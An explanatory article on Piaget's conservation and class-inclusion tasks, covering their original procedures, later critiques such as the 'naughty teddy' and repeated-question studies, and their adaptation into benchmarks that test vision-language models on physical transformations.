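# Piaget's conservation and class-inclusion tasks as tests of whether language models hold stable concepts

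## Piaget's two tasks and why they are given to language models

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) and colleagues in Geneva devised two short tests of how children reason, one on conservation and one on class inclusion. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement, shape or container changes. Water poured from a wide glass into a narrow one stands higher, but the amount is the same. Class inclusion is the relation between a class and a part of it, such as flowers and roses, and the task asks which of the two has more members. Adults find both questions easy, but most five-year-olds get them wrong and tend to make the same few mistakes. Researchers now put these questions to artificial intelligence systems that process text and images. They want to know whether a correct answer comes from tracking the quantity or class in question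 or from following a pattern in the words and images.

Piaget published the main conservation experiments in two books in 1941 (Centre Jean Piaget, 2024). He wrote the one on number with the Polish psychologist Alina Szeminska, after research that began in the early 1930s, and the one on physical quantities with the Swiss psychologist Bärbel Inhelder. The number book appeared in English as *The child's conception of number* (Piaget, 1952). The test with two sticks came later, in a book on children's geometry. The class-inclusion task also came from his work with Szeminska. Inhelder and Piaget returned to it in a study of how children sort and order things, which drew on examinations of 2,159 children and was translated as *The Early Growth of Logic in the Child* (Inhelder and Piaget, 1964).

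Piaget held that success on both tasks marks a child's passage from the preoperational stage to the concrete operational stage, two of his four stages of development. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* (Houdé and Borst, 2014) places the preoperational stage at about ages 2 to 7, when children have language and can let one thing stand for another but reason in ways that look illogical to adults. It places the concrete operational stage at about ages 7 to 12, when children can reason logically, but only about actual objects and events. An "operation" is an action that the child can both carry out and undo in thought, as in seeing that the water could go back into the first glass. Piaget called the ability to undo an action in thought "reversibility".

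### Running the conservation tests

The four common versions of the conservation task follow the same steps. The experimenter shows the child two equal amounts and gets the child to agree that they are equal. While the child watches, the experimenter then changes how one amount looks without changing the amount itself. This step is called the transformation. The experimenter then asks again whether the two amounts are equal.

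JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, gives a script for the number version. The experimenter lays out a row of four red checkers and a row of four blue ones, evenly spaced and matched one to one, then points to each row and asks whether this one has more, that one has more, or both have the same number. The experimenter says "Now, watch me", pushes the checkers in one row closer together, and repeats the question exactly. Spreading the row out is more common, and coins or counters also work. The analysis leaves out any child who got the first question wrong, since that child could not judge the rows equal even when they looked equal. The typical error after spreading is to say that the longer row has more. According to Houdé and Borst, children stop making this error at about six or seven.

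To test conservation of liquid, the experimenter fills two identical glasses to the same level with coloured water, pours one into a glass of another shape, and asks the child whether the new glass holds as much as the untouched one. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, an extract from Nathan Isaacs's account of Piaget's work, describes several variants: a tall narrow vessel, a broad shallow one, two smaller glasses, or a whole row of them. Children of four to five assumed that the quantity had changed. Some noticed the higher level and said there was more water, while others noticed the narrower vessel and said there was less. At about five and a half to six they wavered, and a child might accept that two small glasses held the same as before but then decide that three held more. Between six and a half and eight they answered correctly at once, some remarking that the water had "only been poured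 out".

Piaget also ran this test with beads, which brings it closer to counting. The child drops a blue bead into one container each time a red bead goes into another, so the child has made the two collections equal. Then the child pours the red beads into a taller, thinner container. New Learning Online's *Piaget’s Stages of Child Development* reprints a passage in which Piaget says that children up to about six and a half believe the number of beads has changed. When Piaget asked where the extra beads had come from, the children were surprised at the question. They were interested in how the beads looked and had no theory about where extra ones could have come from.

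The clay version starts from two balls that the child agrees contain the same amount. The experimenter flattens one into a pancake, or rolls it into a sausage, and asks whether there is still as much clay in the one as in the other. Children who do not yet conserve usually pick the piece that now looks bigger, because it is wider or longer. For length, the experimenter lays two equal sticks side by side with their ends level and pushes one of them along a little. A child who fails says that the stick poking out is the longer, attending to the end that has moved ahead and ignoring the one that has fallen behind. (JoVE uses two strings and bends one of them, which is a slightly different problem, since a bent string has changed its shape as well as its place.)

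Children typically succeed at about six to eight, but the age varies. In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) review the developmental work and report that children younger than about five to seven generally fail all four versions of the conservation task. Children past seven or eight tend to become proficient, at different rates for different quantities. They usually master number and length before liquid, so for a while the same child may pass the task with coins and fail it with water.

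A script like JoVE's is also more standardized than Piaget's own method. Ginsburg and Opper (1988), in *The Years 2 through 11*, describe an interview in which the examiner put real objects in front of the child, let the child answer by handling them where possible, and changed the questions along the way. The examiner also challenged the child's answers with the opposite view, on the reasoning that someone who has mastered a concept will hold firm and someone who has not will tend to give way. Most psychologists outside Geneva dropped this method because no two children got quite the same test, which Ginsburg and Opper think was a mistake. The tests that researchers give to language models mostly derive from the fixed script.

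### Running the class-inclusion test

The class-inclusion task uses one question and one picture, which stays the same throughout. The picture shows eight flowers, of which five are asters and three are tulips. The flowers are the superclass, the asters the larger subclass and the tulips the smaller subclass. The experimenter should first make sure that the child knows the words and accepts that asters and tulips are both flowers. Piaget had children begin by sorting pictures of flowers and other things into groups. The experimenter then asks, "Are there more asters or more flowers?"

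Young children typically answer that there are more asters. The correct answer is flowers, since there are eight flowers and only five of them are asters. The children's answer would be correct if the question compared asters with tulips. Researchers have disputed for decades how much the question's odd wording contributes to the error.

In *The class inclusion question*, Politzer (2016) puts success between the ages of eight and nine, averaging over studies of Western schoolchildren. An age group counts as passing once half of its answers are "more flowers", so many children in a passing group still say there are more asters. Houdé and Borst, describing the task with ten daisies and two roses, place the error before the age of seven, which fits Piaget's timetable better than Politzer's later figure. If both tasks mark entry into the concrete operational stage, children should begin to pass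 them at roughly the same age, but Houdé and Borst note that experiments did not confirm Piaget's expectation that classification and conservation develop together.

Children who fail the class-inclusion task can still sort objects into a hierarchy of classes. Ginsburg and Opper report that children of about five to seven, given a mixed heap of shapes, could divide it into straight-sided and curved ones and then split the straight-sided pile into squares and triangles. In Piaget's view, these children could not compare one level of the hierarchy with another and see, for instance, that there must be more squares than blue squares when some of the squares are red.

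### What a model receives

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It answers a question by generating a word or a fragment of a word at a time, and developers train it further so that its answers are useful. A conservation task for such a model is a few sentences that describe everything a child would have seen. For example, two identical glasses hold the same amount of water, and someone pours the water from one of them into a taller, narrower glass. Does either glass now hold more? A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. Usually, a separate component turns each picture into lists of numbers, and training brings these into the same form as the numbers that represent words, so that the model receives the pictures and the question as one sequence.

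Such a model is given a few still images of the pouring, whereas a child watches it happen. For their 2024 test, ConserveBench, Luo and colleagues reduced each of Piaget's four demonstrations to three images. In the length task, the first image shows two straws lying level, the second shows fingers moving one of them, and the third shows the straws out of line. The researchers included text stating that the images depict one continuous process, because they reasoned that without it a model might compare the pictures directly, without accounting for the change that links them.

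ConservationBench, a larger test with a confusingly similar name, comes from an overlapping team. For *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed real coins, straws, coloured liquid and playdough and drew between three and sixteen frames from each film. In one version of the coin task, the model receives seven numbered frames in order, starting with two matched rows and ending with one row spread out. It must then say whether the two rows have the same number of coins in the final image, choosing from three options: the lower row has more, the upper row has more, or they are the same. The researchers shuffled the options so that a habit of picking the first or the last would not raise a model's score.

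The version for language models leaves out some of Piaget's procedure. The model does not have to confirm beforehand that the rows are equal, and nobody challenges its answer. The liquid task also lacks the untouched second glass that a child would still see on the table. Instead, the question compares the liquid in the first image with the liquid in the last. These adaptations are sensible, but they make the test somewhat different.

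### Why these two tasks

One reason to give Piaget's tasks to language models is that a model's apparent successes may come from biases in its data or shortcuts in language rather than a grasp of quantity, as Luo and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. A surface pattern is a regularity in wording or image that predicts the right answer on familiar problems without tracking the quantity or class in question. A stable concept is a capacity whose answers depend only on the relevant quantity or class, even when the look and wording of the problem change. A model relying on either one can get the same score on an ordinary test.

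Piaget's tasks look like a good way to distinguish them, because in each task a misleading appearance conflicts with a fixed fact. In the conservation task, the water stands higher although nobody has added any. In the class-inclusion task, the asters are the most conspicuous group in the picture, but they are all flowers. Anyone who goes by appearance will give a predictable wrong answer, so the mistake shows what the person was attending to.

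This works well for children, who have not read about the experiment. Models very probably have, since the tasks have been in print since 1941 and are a staple of psychology textbooks, usually with the correct answer attached. The surface features of the problem lead a child to the wrong answer, but a model may get the right one by recognising the familiar wording of a story about two glasses, without reasoning about the water. Luo and colleagues stress in the 2026 paper that the classic conservation tests have a further weakness, which is that the correct answer is always "the same". A model that gave this answer by default would get full marks.

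To fix this, they paired every conserving film with a non-conserving control, a matched problem in which the quantity really does change. The experimenter adds a coin while spreading the row, leaves some of the water in the first glass, or keeps some of the playdough in their hand. The straws are extendable, so one can get longer as it moves. "The same" is now the wrong answer, though the scene looks much like the one in the conserving film.

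In the class-inclusion task, there are more flowers than asters as long as the picture contains at least one tulip. Changing the numbers of asters and tulips therefore can't produce a matching version with a different correct answer. A model that had only learned to name the wider category would answer every such version correctly, so a researcher would have to change the question to detect the habit.

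## What conservation is and what Piaget took a correct answer to show

A person shows conservation by judging that a measure of something (its number, length, volume or mass) must have stayed the same after a transformation that changed how it looks but not that measure. In *Conservation Piaget*, Papert describes this more loosely as the child recognising something as "unchanged in the midst of flux". His wording leaves out the "must", but Piaget was not satisfied with a child who only noticed that two amounts were equal.

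Some notation helps here. Call the untouched object A and the other one B, and let B′ be B after the transformation. Write *q* for whichever quantity the question is about. A child can then reach the right answer in three lines:

- *q*(A) = *q*(B), as the child agreed at the start.
- *q*(B′) = *q*(B), because the transformation left the quantity alone.
- So *q*(A) = *q*(B′).

Conservation is the middle line, the claim that pouring the liquid doesn't change its amount. The conclusion also requires a small logical step, that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. The liquid test for vision-language models has no untouched glass to compare against, so it measures only conservation.

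Suppose B is a row of six coins with their centres 3 cm apart, so the row is 15 cm long from the first centre to the last. Spreading the coins to 5 cm apart lengthens it to 25 cm. The number of coins is the length divided by the gap, plus one, which is 15/3 + 1 = 6 before and 25/5 + 1 = 6 after. With the beakers, the volume is the area of the base times the height of the water. Water 6 cm high on a base of 40 cm² has a volume of 240 cm³, and the same water stands 12 cm high on a base of 20 cm². Nobody expects a six-year-old to do this arithmetic, so Piaget needed another explanation of how children become sure of the answer.

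### From centration to conservation

Piaget called the young child's mistake centration, which means attending to only one dimension of a scene and judging by it. Ginsburg and Opper reprint his interview with a child of four years and four months who had put one flower into each of ten vases. When the examiner took out the flowers and bunched them together, the child said that there were more vases. The child then agreed that the flowers would still fill the vases, one in each, "because there are enough". But when the examiner moved the vases close together and spaced out the flowers, the child said that there were more flowers.

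A slightly older child may notice both dimensions but use them one at a time. Per, aged five years and seven months, said that the longer of two rows of sweets had more because it was a longer line. A moment later Per said that the shorter row had more because it was "a little bundle". In Piaget's account, children begin to conserve when they consider both dimensions at once and attend to the change itself as well as to how things look before and after it. In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) called the grasp of momentary states the "figurative" aspect of thought and the grasp of changes between them the "operative" aspect. He held that a person can understand a state only through the changes that lead to it or from it.

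Children who conserve give three kinds of reason. The compensation argument is that the water is higher but the glass is narrower, so the two differences cancel out. The reversibility argument is that pouring the water back would return it to its original level. The identity argument is that it is the same water, with none added or taken away.

None of these reasons is a complete proof. "Taller but narrower" is true of a glass that holds more, one that holds less and one that holds the same, and only measurement would show which. A child who offers this reason is probably explaining an answer they already believe. Reversibility is not complete proof either. A stretched rubber band returns to its old length when released, but it was longer in the meantime, so being able to undo a change does not show that the quantity stayed the same throughout.

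Piaget knew that younger children have part of this knowledge. The child with the flowers could predict that they would fit back into the vases. Ginsburg and Opper call this "empirical reversibility", as distinct from undoing the change in thought. Such a child treats pouring out and pouring back as two unrelated events, while an older child sees one action on the same water that can go in either direction. Younger children also understand part of identity. Preoperational children readily say that it is the same water but insist that there is now more of it. They do not connect "the same water, none added, none lost" with "the same amount". Of the three reasons, identity comes closest to justifying the answer, and the other two seem to depend on it.

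### Why Piaget did not stop at the answer

A child can say "the same" by guessing, or by repeating what they said before the pouring, so Piaget asked children to explain their answers. He accepted one good reason, since few children give all three. Ginsburg and Opper add that children who have been conserving for a while find the question silly and see nothing to explain.

The examiner's challenges to right answers also helped to rule out guessing. In the liquid task, the examiner might tell a child who had just said "the same" that another child thought the tall glass held more, because the water came up higher. The examiner also poured the water back between trials and then into different glasses (a wide one, a thin one and several small ones), and counted the child as conserving only if the answer held every time. Piaget had started using real objects in this way because his earlier interviews,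 about things the child could not see, relied too heavily on language.

Piaget's underlying interest was in necessity. *Learning Development and Education*, another chapter from the same book, points out that a child who watches someone weigh a ball of clay, roll it into a sausage and weigh it again may learn that the weight stays constant without understanding why, and may not apply the lesson to other objects. By contrast, the account of Piaget's work in UEFAP describes children who conserve declaring unprompted that a number "must" stay the same unless someone adds to it or takes from it.

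Duckworth (1964) explains in *Piaget Rediscovered* that when a child said the liquid had stayed the same, Piaget took this as a sign of a certain structure of mental operations, which made the task a useful indicator of intellectual level. She was discussing experimenters who set out to teach four- and five-year-olds this fact. If an adult can teach the answer without the structure, the answer alone is weak evidence of the structure.

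"Necessity" fits some of the tasks better than others. Moving coins cannot change how many there are, and it is hard to imagine what it would mean if it did. With liquids, volume can change even when nobody removes anything. For example, a litre of alcohol mixed with a litre of water takes up a little less than two litres. Water keeps its volume when poured because of how water behaves, so a child who says the amount "must" be the same is relying on some knowledge of liquids as well as on logic.

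### Three abilities that resemble conservation

Perceptual constancy is the ability to see an object as having a steady size, shape or colour while the view of it changes. A plate seen at an angle still looks round, and a friend walking away does not seem to shrink. In these cases the object has not changed, and perception corrects for the viewpoint. In a conservation task the water does change shape. The child correctly sees that it stands higher, but must not take that to mean there is more of it.

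Object permanence, which children acquire in infancy, is knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Conservation concerns how much of a thing there is. A five-year-old who thinks the tall glass holds more water still knows that the water exists.

Counting is the easiest of the three to confuse with conservation. Ginsburg and Opper describe a child of five years and three months who said that a row of six glasses had more than a row of six bottles because it was longer. When asked to count, the child counted six of each. The examiner then suggested that there must be the same number of each, but the child replied that there were "more where it's bigger". The child did not treat the equal counts as relevant to which row had more. It is also possible to conserve without counting. If every seat in a hall has one person in it and nobody is standing, there are as many people as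 seats. This remains true after everyone has walked out to the lobby, and we can know it without knowing how many people there are.

### When the final scene gives the answer away

Counting also makes the tasks unequal as tests. In the coin task, everything needed for a correct answer is still on the table at the end, so someone who comes in after the coins have moved can count both rows and say that they match. The same person can compare the sticks by lining them up again, or by noticing that each extends past the other by the same amount at opposite ends.

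A visitor who sees only the final state of the liquid or clay probably can't tell by looking whether the amounts are equal, though a ruler and some geometry would settle it for the glasses, and scales for the clay. To answer without measuring, a person has to know that the amounts started out equal and that the transformation neither added nor removed anything. A correct answer about liquid or clay is therefore better evidence of conservation than a correct answer about coins, which a child, or a model given a picture of the final rows, could get by counting.

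### Hard cases

If conservation means judging correctly what a transformation does to a quantity, the definition should also work for transformations that change the quantity. The table lists examples using the coins and glasses described earlier and a 40 cm loop of string.

| What happens | Quantity asked about | Before | After | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone spreads out six coins | Number | 6 | 6 | The same |
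| Someone spreads them out and adds one | Number | 6 | 7 | More |
| Someone spreads them out and removes one | Number | 6 | 5 | Fewer |
| Someone pours water into the narrower glass | Volume in the glass | 240 cm³ | 240 cm³ | The same |
| Someone spills a little while pouring | Volume in the glass | 240 cm³ | 220 cm³ | Less |
| Someone pulls a square loop into an oblong | Perimeter | 40 cm | 40 cm | The same |
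| Someone pulls a square loop into an oblong | Area enclosed | 100 cm² | 75 cm² | Less |

The string is the most awkward case because all three of Piaget's reasons can be given for the wrong answer, that the area stays the same. A square with sides of 10 cm and an oblong measuring 15 cm by 5 cm have the same perimeter, but the oblong encloses a quarter less area. It is true that the oblong is longer but narrower, that someone could pull it back into a square, and that nobody has added or removed any string. Conservation therefore requires knowing not only the three reasons but also which quantities a given transformation affects. A good answer about the string would have to distinguish its length from the area it encloses.

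After the spill, the water in the narrow glass still stands at 11 cm, much higher than the original 6 cm, but there is less of it. A child who says "less, because you spilled some" has understood conservation. The total is unchanged if one includes the puddle, so the question has to specify either the water in the glass or all the water. Every real pour leaves a few drops behind, so the judgement that the amount must be the same is conditional on nothing being lost.

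If the experimenter adds a coin to a row while spreading it out, a child who judges by length will be right by accident, because the longer row also has more coins. If the experimenter instead removes a coin while spreading the row, both that child and anyone who always answers "the same" will be wrong, because the longer row now has fewer coins.

In the table, where the quantity often changes, that person would be right in only three cases out of seven. They do not have conservation, since their answer does not depend on what happened to the quantity. Trying to talk them out of their answer might not reveal this either, because someone can hold to a fixed answer as firmly as to one they understand. A case in which the amount changes, such as a non-conserving control, does reveal it.

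Ginsburg and Opper describe an experiment from late in Piaget's life in which the right answer changed from "no" to "yes" within a single interview. The examiner removed a piece from a ball of clay and asked whether there was still the same amount. Children said no, because a piece was gone. The examiner then stuck the piece onto the other side of the ball and asked again, and the children said the amount was the same as at the start. A child who gave the same reply both times would have failed, but children succeeded at a very young age. Piaget thought they did so because they understood the change as a displacement, in which whatever arrives in one place has left another.

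### Different quantities at different ages

A child who passes every check on one quantity may still fail on another. Piaget tested weight by letting the child see two balls of clay balance on scales, rolling one into a sausage and asking whether they would still balance. To test volume, the examiner lowered the two balls into identical glasses of water, and the child saw the water rise equally in both. The examiner then took the balls out, reshaped one and asked whether the water would rise as far as before.

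Ginsburg and Opper report that children conserve the amount of clay at about six or seven, its weight at nine or ten and its volume at eleven or twelve. Piaget called this spread "horizontal décalage", from the French for a gap or time lag. Children use the same arguments for all three, sometimes in the same words. A seven-year-old may explain that the sausage has as much clay as the ball because nobody has added or taken away any, and then say that the sausage is heavier because it is longer.

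This is a problem for Piaget's theory because he held that the mental operations behind conservation form a single connected system. A child who can mentally undo the rolling when asked about the amount of clay should also be able to do so when asked about its weight, since the rolling is the same. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, begin their assessment of this stage by asking whether such overall structures exist and whether the expected correlations between tasks hold. The experiments that Houdé and Borst mention raise the same problem, since they failed to show classification and conservation developing together.

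Differences between groups of children are weaker evidence against a single structure than inconsistency within one child. A structure could develop sooner in one place than in another, but it is much harder to see how a child could both have and lack it on the same afternoon. According to Ginsburg and Opper, children in Martinique were about four years behind those in Geneva, and rural Thai children about three, but children in different cultures went through the same sequence of failing, wavering and then conserving.

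Piaget replied that thinking at this age is concrete, so a child has to work out each kind of quantity separately. This describes the lag but doesn't really explain it. A more promising explanation is that the later tasks require extra knowledge. To answer the question about volume, a child has to know that how far a sunken object raises the water depends on its volume, not its weight. A child who doesn't know this could reason well and still fail. But if success depends so much on what a child knows about clay, weight or water, a correct answer about one quantity is poor evidence of a general ability to conserve.

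## Why children who understand conservation may still fail the test

A wrong answer on a conservation task can be as hard to interpret as a right one. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they show on a particular test. A child may get the right answer by guessing or counting the coins, without understanding conservation. A child who understands it may still fail because the question confused them or they forgot how the scene began, which psychologists call a false negative.

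Gelman and Baillargeon note that many researchers have found the same errors in young children, and that the dispute is over what the errors mean. In *Cognitive Development*, Gelman (1978) identified an unstated assumption in the usual interpretation, that Piaget's task is the one true test of the capacity and a child who fails it must therefore lack the capacity. Critics of that assumption changed the procedure but still tested the same concept. If many more children then passed, something other than a missing concept had probably caused the failures on the original task.

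Gelman describes work by Hornblum and Overton in which elderly people failed conservation tasks but quickly began to answer correctly after a little feedback. It is hard to believe that the feedback taught them what children take years to learn. They more likely had the competence all along.

Inferring understanding from success on an easier version of a task is riskier with children, because the easier version may also let a child reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Most replies to the critics make this argument.

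### Blaming the teddy bear

In the standard number task, an adult tells the child to watch, deliberately changes the length of one row, and asks which row has more. Adults rarely do such things for no reason, so the child may think the question is about length and answer accordingly.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson (1974) tested this idea in *Conservation Accidents* by making the change look unintended. They gave number and length tasks to 80 children aged between four years two months and six years three months. Each child saw the experimenter make the change on purpose in one condition and a "naughty" teddy bear make it in the other. Only 13 of the 80 conserved when the change was deliberate, compared with 50 when it seemed accidental, so at least 37 children passed with the bear and failed without it.

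JoVE adapts its number script in the same way. The experimenter introduces a teddy bear that sometimes escapes from its box and spoils the game. Later, the experimenter acts surprised, cries out that the bear is coming, and pushes one row together with its paws. The child puts the bear back in its box before the second question. In a trial with 20 children aged four to six, each of whom saw only one version, 62% of answers were correct when the bear disturbed the row and 12% when the experimenter changed it deliberately. The trial was small, but these figures are very close to the original 62% and 16%.

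Both versions use the same counters and the same question. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* cites the experiment as an example of changing how children interpret a question without changing the structure of the task. On this reading, many four- and five-year-olds know that moving counters doesn't change their number, but the adult's behaviour leads them to think the question is about something else.

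Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson (1980) replicated the accident result but raised two doubts about it. One was that the rows had only four counters each. People can recognise about four objects at a glance without counting, so a child might see that both rows still had four. A pass would then be weaker evidence of conservation, just as it is when a child counts the final rows. The small number of counters could not by itself explain why the bear helped, since the rows had just as few when the experimenter moved them.

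Their other doubt was whether the bear distracted children from the change. A child who has just watched the bear attack the game, and has then put the bear away, may have paid little attention to the counters. That child could repeat the earlier answer, "the same", and be correct by accident.

Moore and Frye (1986) tested whether the bear distracts children by adding trials in which the number of objects really changed. If the bear only makes the question clearer, it should help children on these trials too. If it makes them overlook what happened, they should wrongly keep saying "the same." They found that the accident improved children's answers when the quantity stayed the same but made them worse when it changed. At least part of the bear's benefit therefore came from children not noticing the change. McGarrigle and Donaldson's 50 successes probably include some children who understood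 and some who were not paying attention, and a test on which "the same" is always correct cannot separate them.

In the original study, 30 of the 80 children still did not conserve when the bear disturbed the objects by accident. Misreading the experimenter's intentions can hardly explain those failures.

### Asking only once

A second possible reason is that the experimenter asks the same question before and after the transformation. Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, compare this with a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "yes" and asks again. The child learns that a repeated question means the first answer was wrong. Four- and five-year-olds are also more likely to change an answer when the person asking again seems to know the truth, as the adult running an experiment does.

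Rose and Blank (1974) left out the first question, so the child saw the two equal amounts and the transformation but judged only once, at the end. Six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly under this procedure than under Piaget's.

Samuel and Bryant (1984) repeated the experiment with more ages and materials. According to ShortCutsTV's teaching notes, *Samuel & Bryant (1984)* (2011), the researchers divided 252 children aged five and a half to eight into four age groups and split each group among three conditions. Some children got the standard task with two questions. Others saw the same steps but answered only the final question. The rest saw only the final arrangement, which Samuel and Bryant called the "fixed array". All three conditions tested mass with squashed cylinders of Plasticine, number with spread-out rows of counters, and volume with glasses of different shapes.

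The fixed-array condition checked how children reached their answers. Children in this condition had not seen the amounts start out equal, so they could judge only by what was in front of them. If they had done as well as the children who saw the transformation and answered once, the one-question version would have been testing eyesight or counting. In general the one-question group did better, so some of those children must have been using what they had seen earlier. The one-question group also did better than children who answered twice, for most ages and most materials. Older children did better than younger ones in every condition, and number was the easiest of the three quantities.

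Samuel and Bryant concluded that repeating the question leads children who can conserve to make errors. The advantage of asking only once is slightly larger than the scores show, because the usual procedure lets researchers exclude children who misjudge the amounts at the start. Without a first question, those children stay in the one-question group and lower its score.

Even so, asking twice may do harm by interfering with memory. Porpodas (1987) argued that the additional talk makes the child forget the starting amounts by the time the second question comes. Gelman reports an experiment by Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan which suggested that some children fail the liquid task because they forget the initial state of the glasses. Such children answer wrongly because they no longer remember that the two amounts were equal, not because they are trying to please anyone.

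Baucal and colleagues devised a way to isolate children's sensitivity to the repeated question. They tested 104 first-graders in a suburb of Belgrade, aged seven years two months to eight years three months. Each child did the standard liquid task and a modified one, in which the experimenter poured the juice into a third glass of the same shape as the first two, so the juice looked the same as before. A child who changed their answer from equal to unequal in the modified task could not have been fooled by the height of the juice. The table shows how many children gave each pattern of answers.

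| In the modified task, the child | Failed the standard task | Passed the standard task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Kept their answer | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Total | 75 | 29 | 104 |

More than half of the children changed their answer even though nothing looked different, which is strong evidence that something about the conversation affects their answers. Those who changed it were also more likely to fail the standard task (81% against 61%). But 28 of the 46 children who kept their answer in the modified task still failed the standard one, and the repeated question is a poor explanation for their failure.

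If the difference between the two groups came entirely from sensitivity to being asked twice, the repeated question would account for roughly 12 of the 75 failures. Of the 58 children who changed their answer, 47 failed the standard task, but only about 35 would have failed at the same rate as the other 46 children. The estimate of 12 may be too low, since a child who resists changing an answer when the juice looks the same may find it harder to resist when it looks different.

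Eleven children changed their answer in the modified task but passed the standard one, which should not happen if being asked twice misleads a child in both. Baucal and colleagues suggest that repeating a question seems natural after the juice has visibly changed, but odd when nothing has. The link between the two tasks was statistically significant only among children who did the modified task first, possibly because a seemingly pointless question made them suspicious of the next one.

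The researchers also recorded pairs of children discussing the tasks, and one exchange suggests a less social reason for changing an answer. A boy and a girl who had both passed the standard task were looking at juice in two identical glasses. They agreed that the glasses were the same size, but the boy decided that the experimenter had "poured a little bit more juice" into one of them. A child who is asked the same question twice may reasonably look harder the second time and find a tiny difference.

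### What younger children know about number

If the standard procedure hides what children know, a very different one might reveal it at a much younger age. Mehler and Bever (1967) made the boldest claim of this kind, that children have conservation at two and three, lose it, and recover it after about four and a half. They showed very young children two equal rows of four objects, then added two objects to one row and rearranged them so that the row of six was shorter than the row of four. When asked which row had more, many two-year-olds chose the row of six, while children of about four did so less often.

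Their task did not test conservation in Piaget's sense, because the number of objects had changed. "The same" was therefore the wrong answer, and a child who preferred the more crowded row would have been right without considering number. Courtney and Rothenberg (1968) repeated the procedure in *Conservation of Number in Very Young Children*, with children aged two years four months to four years seven months. A similar share of the whole sample "conserved", but success did not decline and then recover with age. Extremely few of the children passed a fuller measure of conservation. Gelman also reports Hunt's finding that experimenters came closest to reproducing the two-year-olds' success when they had been told to expect it.

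Gelman's own "magic" task, first published in 1972, has held up better. The experimenter shows the child a plate of three toy mice and a plate of two, and calls the plate with three the winner. The experimenter then covers the plates, moves them around and lets the child find the winner. After several rounds, the experimenter secretly removes a mouse from the winning plate, adds one, or changes the spacing between the mice.

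Children of three and four were surprised when a mouse had gone or an extra one had appeared, but not when the mice had moved apart or closer together. In her 1978 review, Gelman describes the same pattern at ages two and a half to five, with sets of two to five objects. The children noticed changes in spacing, colour and even the kind of object, but said these made no difference to the number. When an object was missing, they said someone must have taken it.

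The missing mouse works like a non-conserving control, so these answers are better evidence than a correct "the same" on Piaget's task. The procedure also removes both social problems, because no adult openly rearranges anything and the child has no reason to think the adult is asking about length.

It is also easier in ways that may be important. The child compares one small set with a memory of the same set, so there is no second row whose length suggests a wrong answer. Gelman did not claim that three-year-olds understand number as fully as eight-year-olds do. In her account, young children must first work out exactly how many objects there are, usually by counting, before they can reason about how spreading out or removing objects affects that number. They do have real knowledge, but they can apply it only to sets small enough for them to count. An older child can reason about two matched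 rows without counting them.

Houdé and Borst describe an experiment in which Wynn looked for a sense of number in babies of four and five months. The babies watched a show with Mickey Mouse figures, and they looked longer when one figure plus another appeared to make one or three than when they made two. Other researchers have obtained the same result, but psychologists disagree about whether the babies are calculating. Looking longer at an impossible scene is also very different from judging that spreading out a row doesn't change the number of objects in it.

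The speed with which some children learn to conserve also suggests hidden competence. Botvin and Murray worked with first-graders who had failed to conserve mass, weight, amount and number. Some of them joined a discussion with children who could conserve, while others only watched each child at the table give an opening answer about mass and weight. Both groups improved dramatically, including on number and amount. Gelman asks how such a brief experience could help so much unless the children already knew a good deal about what changes a quantity.

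The children's reasons are better evidence than the spread to number and amount, because a child who had only learned that "the same" was the approved answer would also give it for every other quantity. Children who already conserved tended to argue from compensation and reversibility. The newly successful children more often said that nothing had been added or taken away, or that the change was irrelevant, so they were not simply copying what they had heard. Gelman's younger children drew the same distinctions in the magic task.

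### The rule that longer means more

A child who only wants to change an answer could name either row, but young children usually choose the longer one. Houdé and Borst explain this with a learned rule, "length equals number", which children apply quickly and without much thought. On their account, a six-year-old may also be able to work out the correct answer, but must first hold back the habitual, misleading one, a process called inhibition.

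The rule is a sensible one to learn. Poirel, Borst and colleagues (2012), in *Number Conservation is Related to Children’s Prefrontal Inhibitory Control*, point out that in most scenes a larger number of objects takes up more space. Houdé and Borst add that children's books train the association, with pages showing one giraffe, then two hippopotamuses, then three crocodiles, in ever longer lines. If this is correct, preschoolers fail Piaget's task partly because of something they have learned. (Vision-language models, whose mistakes follow a different pattern, would need a different explanation.)

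The main behavioural evidence comes from a technique called negative priming. When people have just suppressed a response, they are usually slower to use it on the next problem. Psychologists can therefore detect suppression by making the suppressed response useful again and timing the answer. Houdé and Guichart (2001) applied this to number with pairs of problems on a screen:

- In a test pair, the first problem showed two rows with the same number of objects but different lengths. To answer correctly, the child had to ignore length.
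- The second problem showed two rows in which the longer one really did have more objects, so the length rule now gave the right answer.
- In a control pair, the first problem showed the objects of one row arranged vertically. The length rule was of no use, and the child had to count.
- The second problem in the control pair was of the same kind as in the test pair, with more objects in the longer row.

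Houdé and Guichart found that children solved the second problem more slowly in the test pairs than in the control pairs, although it was equally easy in both. The natural explanation is that the children had just suppressed the length rule and needed time to bring it back. Tiredness from the first problem seems less likely, since the control pairs also began with a problem that took some effort.

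The result, which concerns children who answered the first problem correctly, suggests that children who pass still have the length rule and must suppress it, rather than having replaced it with a better one. Adults seem to do the same. In a later version of the experiment, adults showed a larger electrical brain response, of a type that researchers associate with inhibition, when the suppressed rule became useful again. Houdé's laboratory has also reported a similar slowing in class inclusion.

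Houdé and Guichart's experiment did not quite test conservation, because the children never saw a row being spread out. They saw two finished rows and could count them, so the experiment shows that length interferes with comparing numbers. Houdé and Borst acknowledge this objection and answer it with brain studies that used a task closer to Piaget's. Borst, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task*, investigated whether adults still inhibit the rule when they first accept that two rows are equal and then see one lengthen. Houdé and Borst report that adults do.

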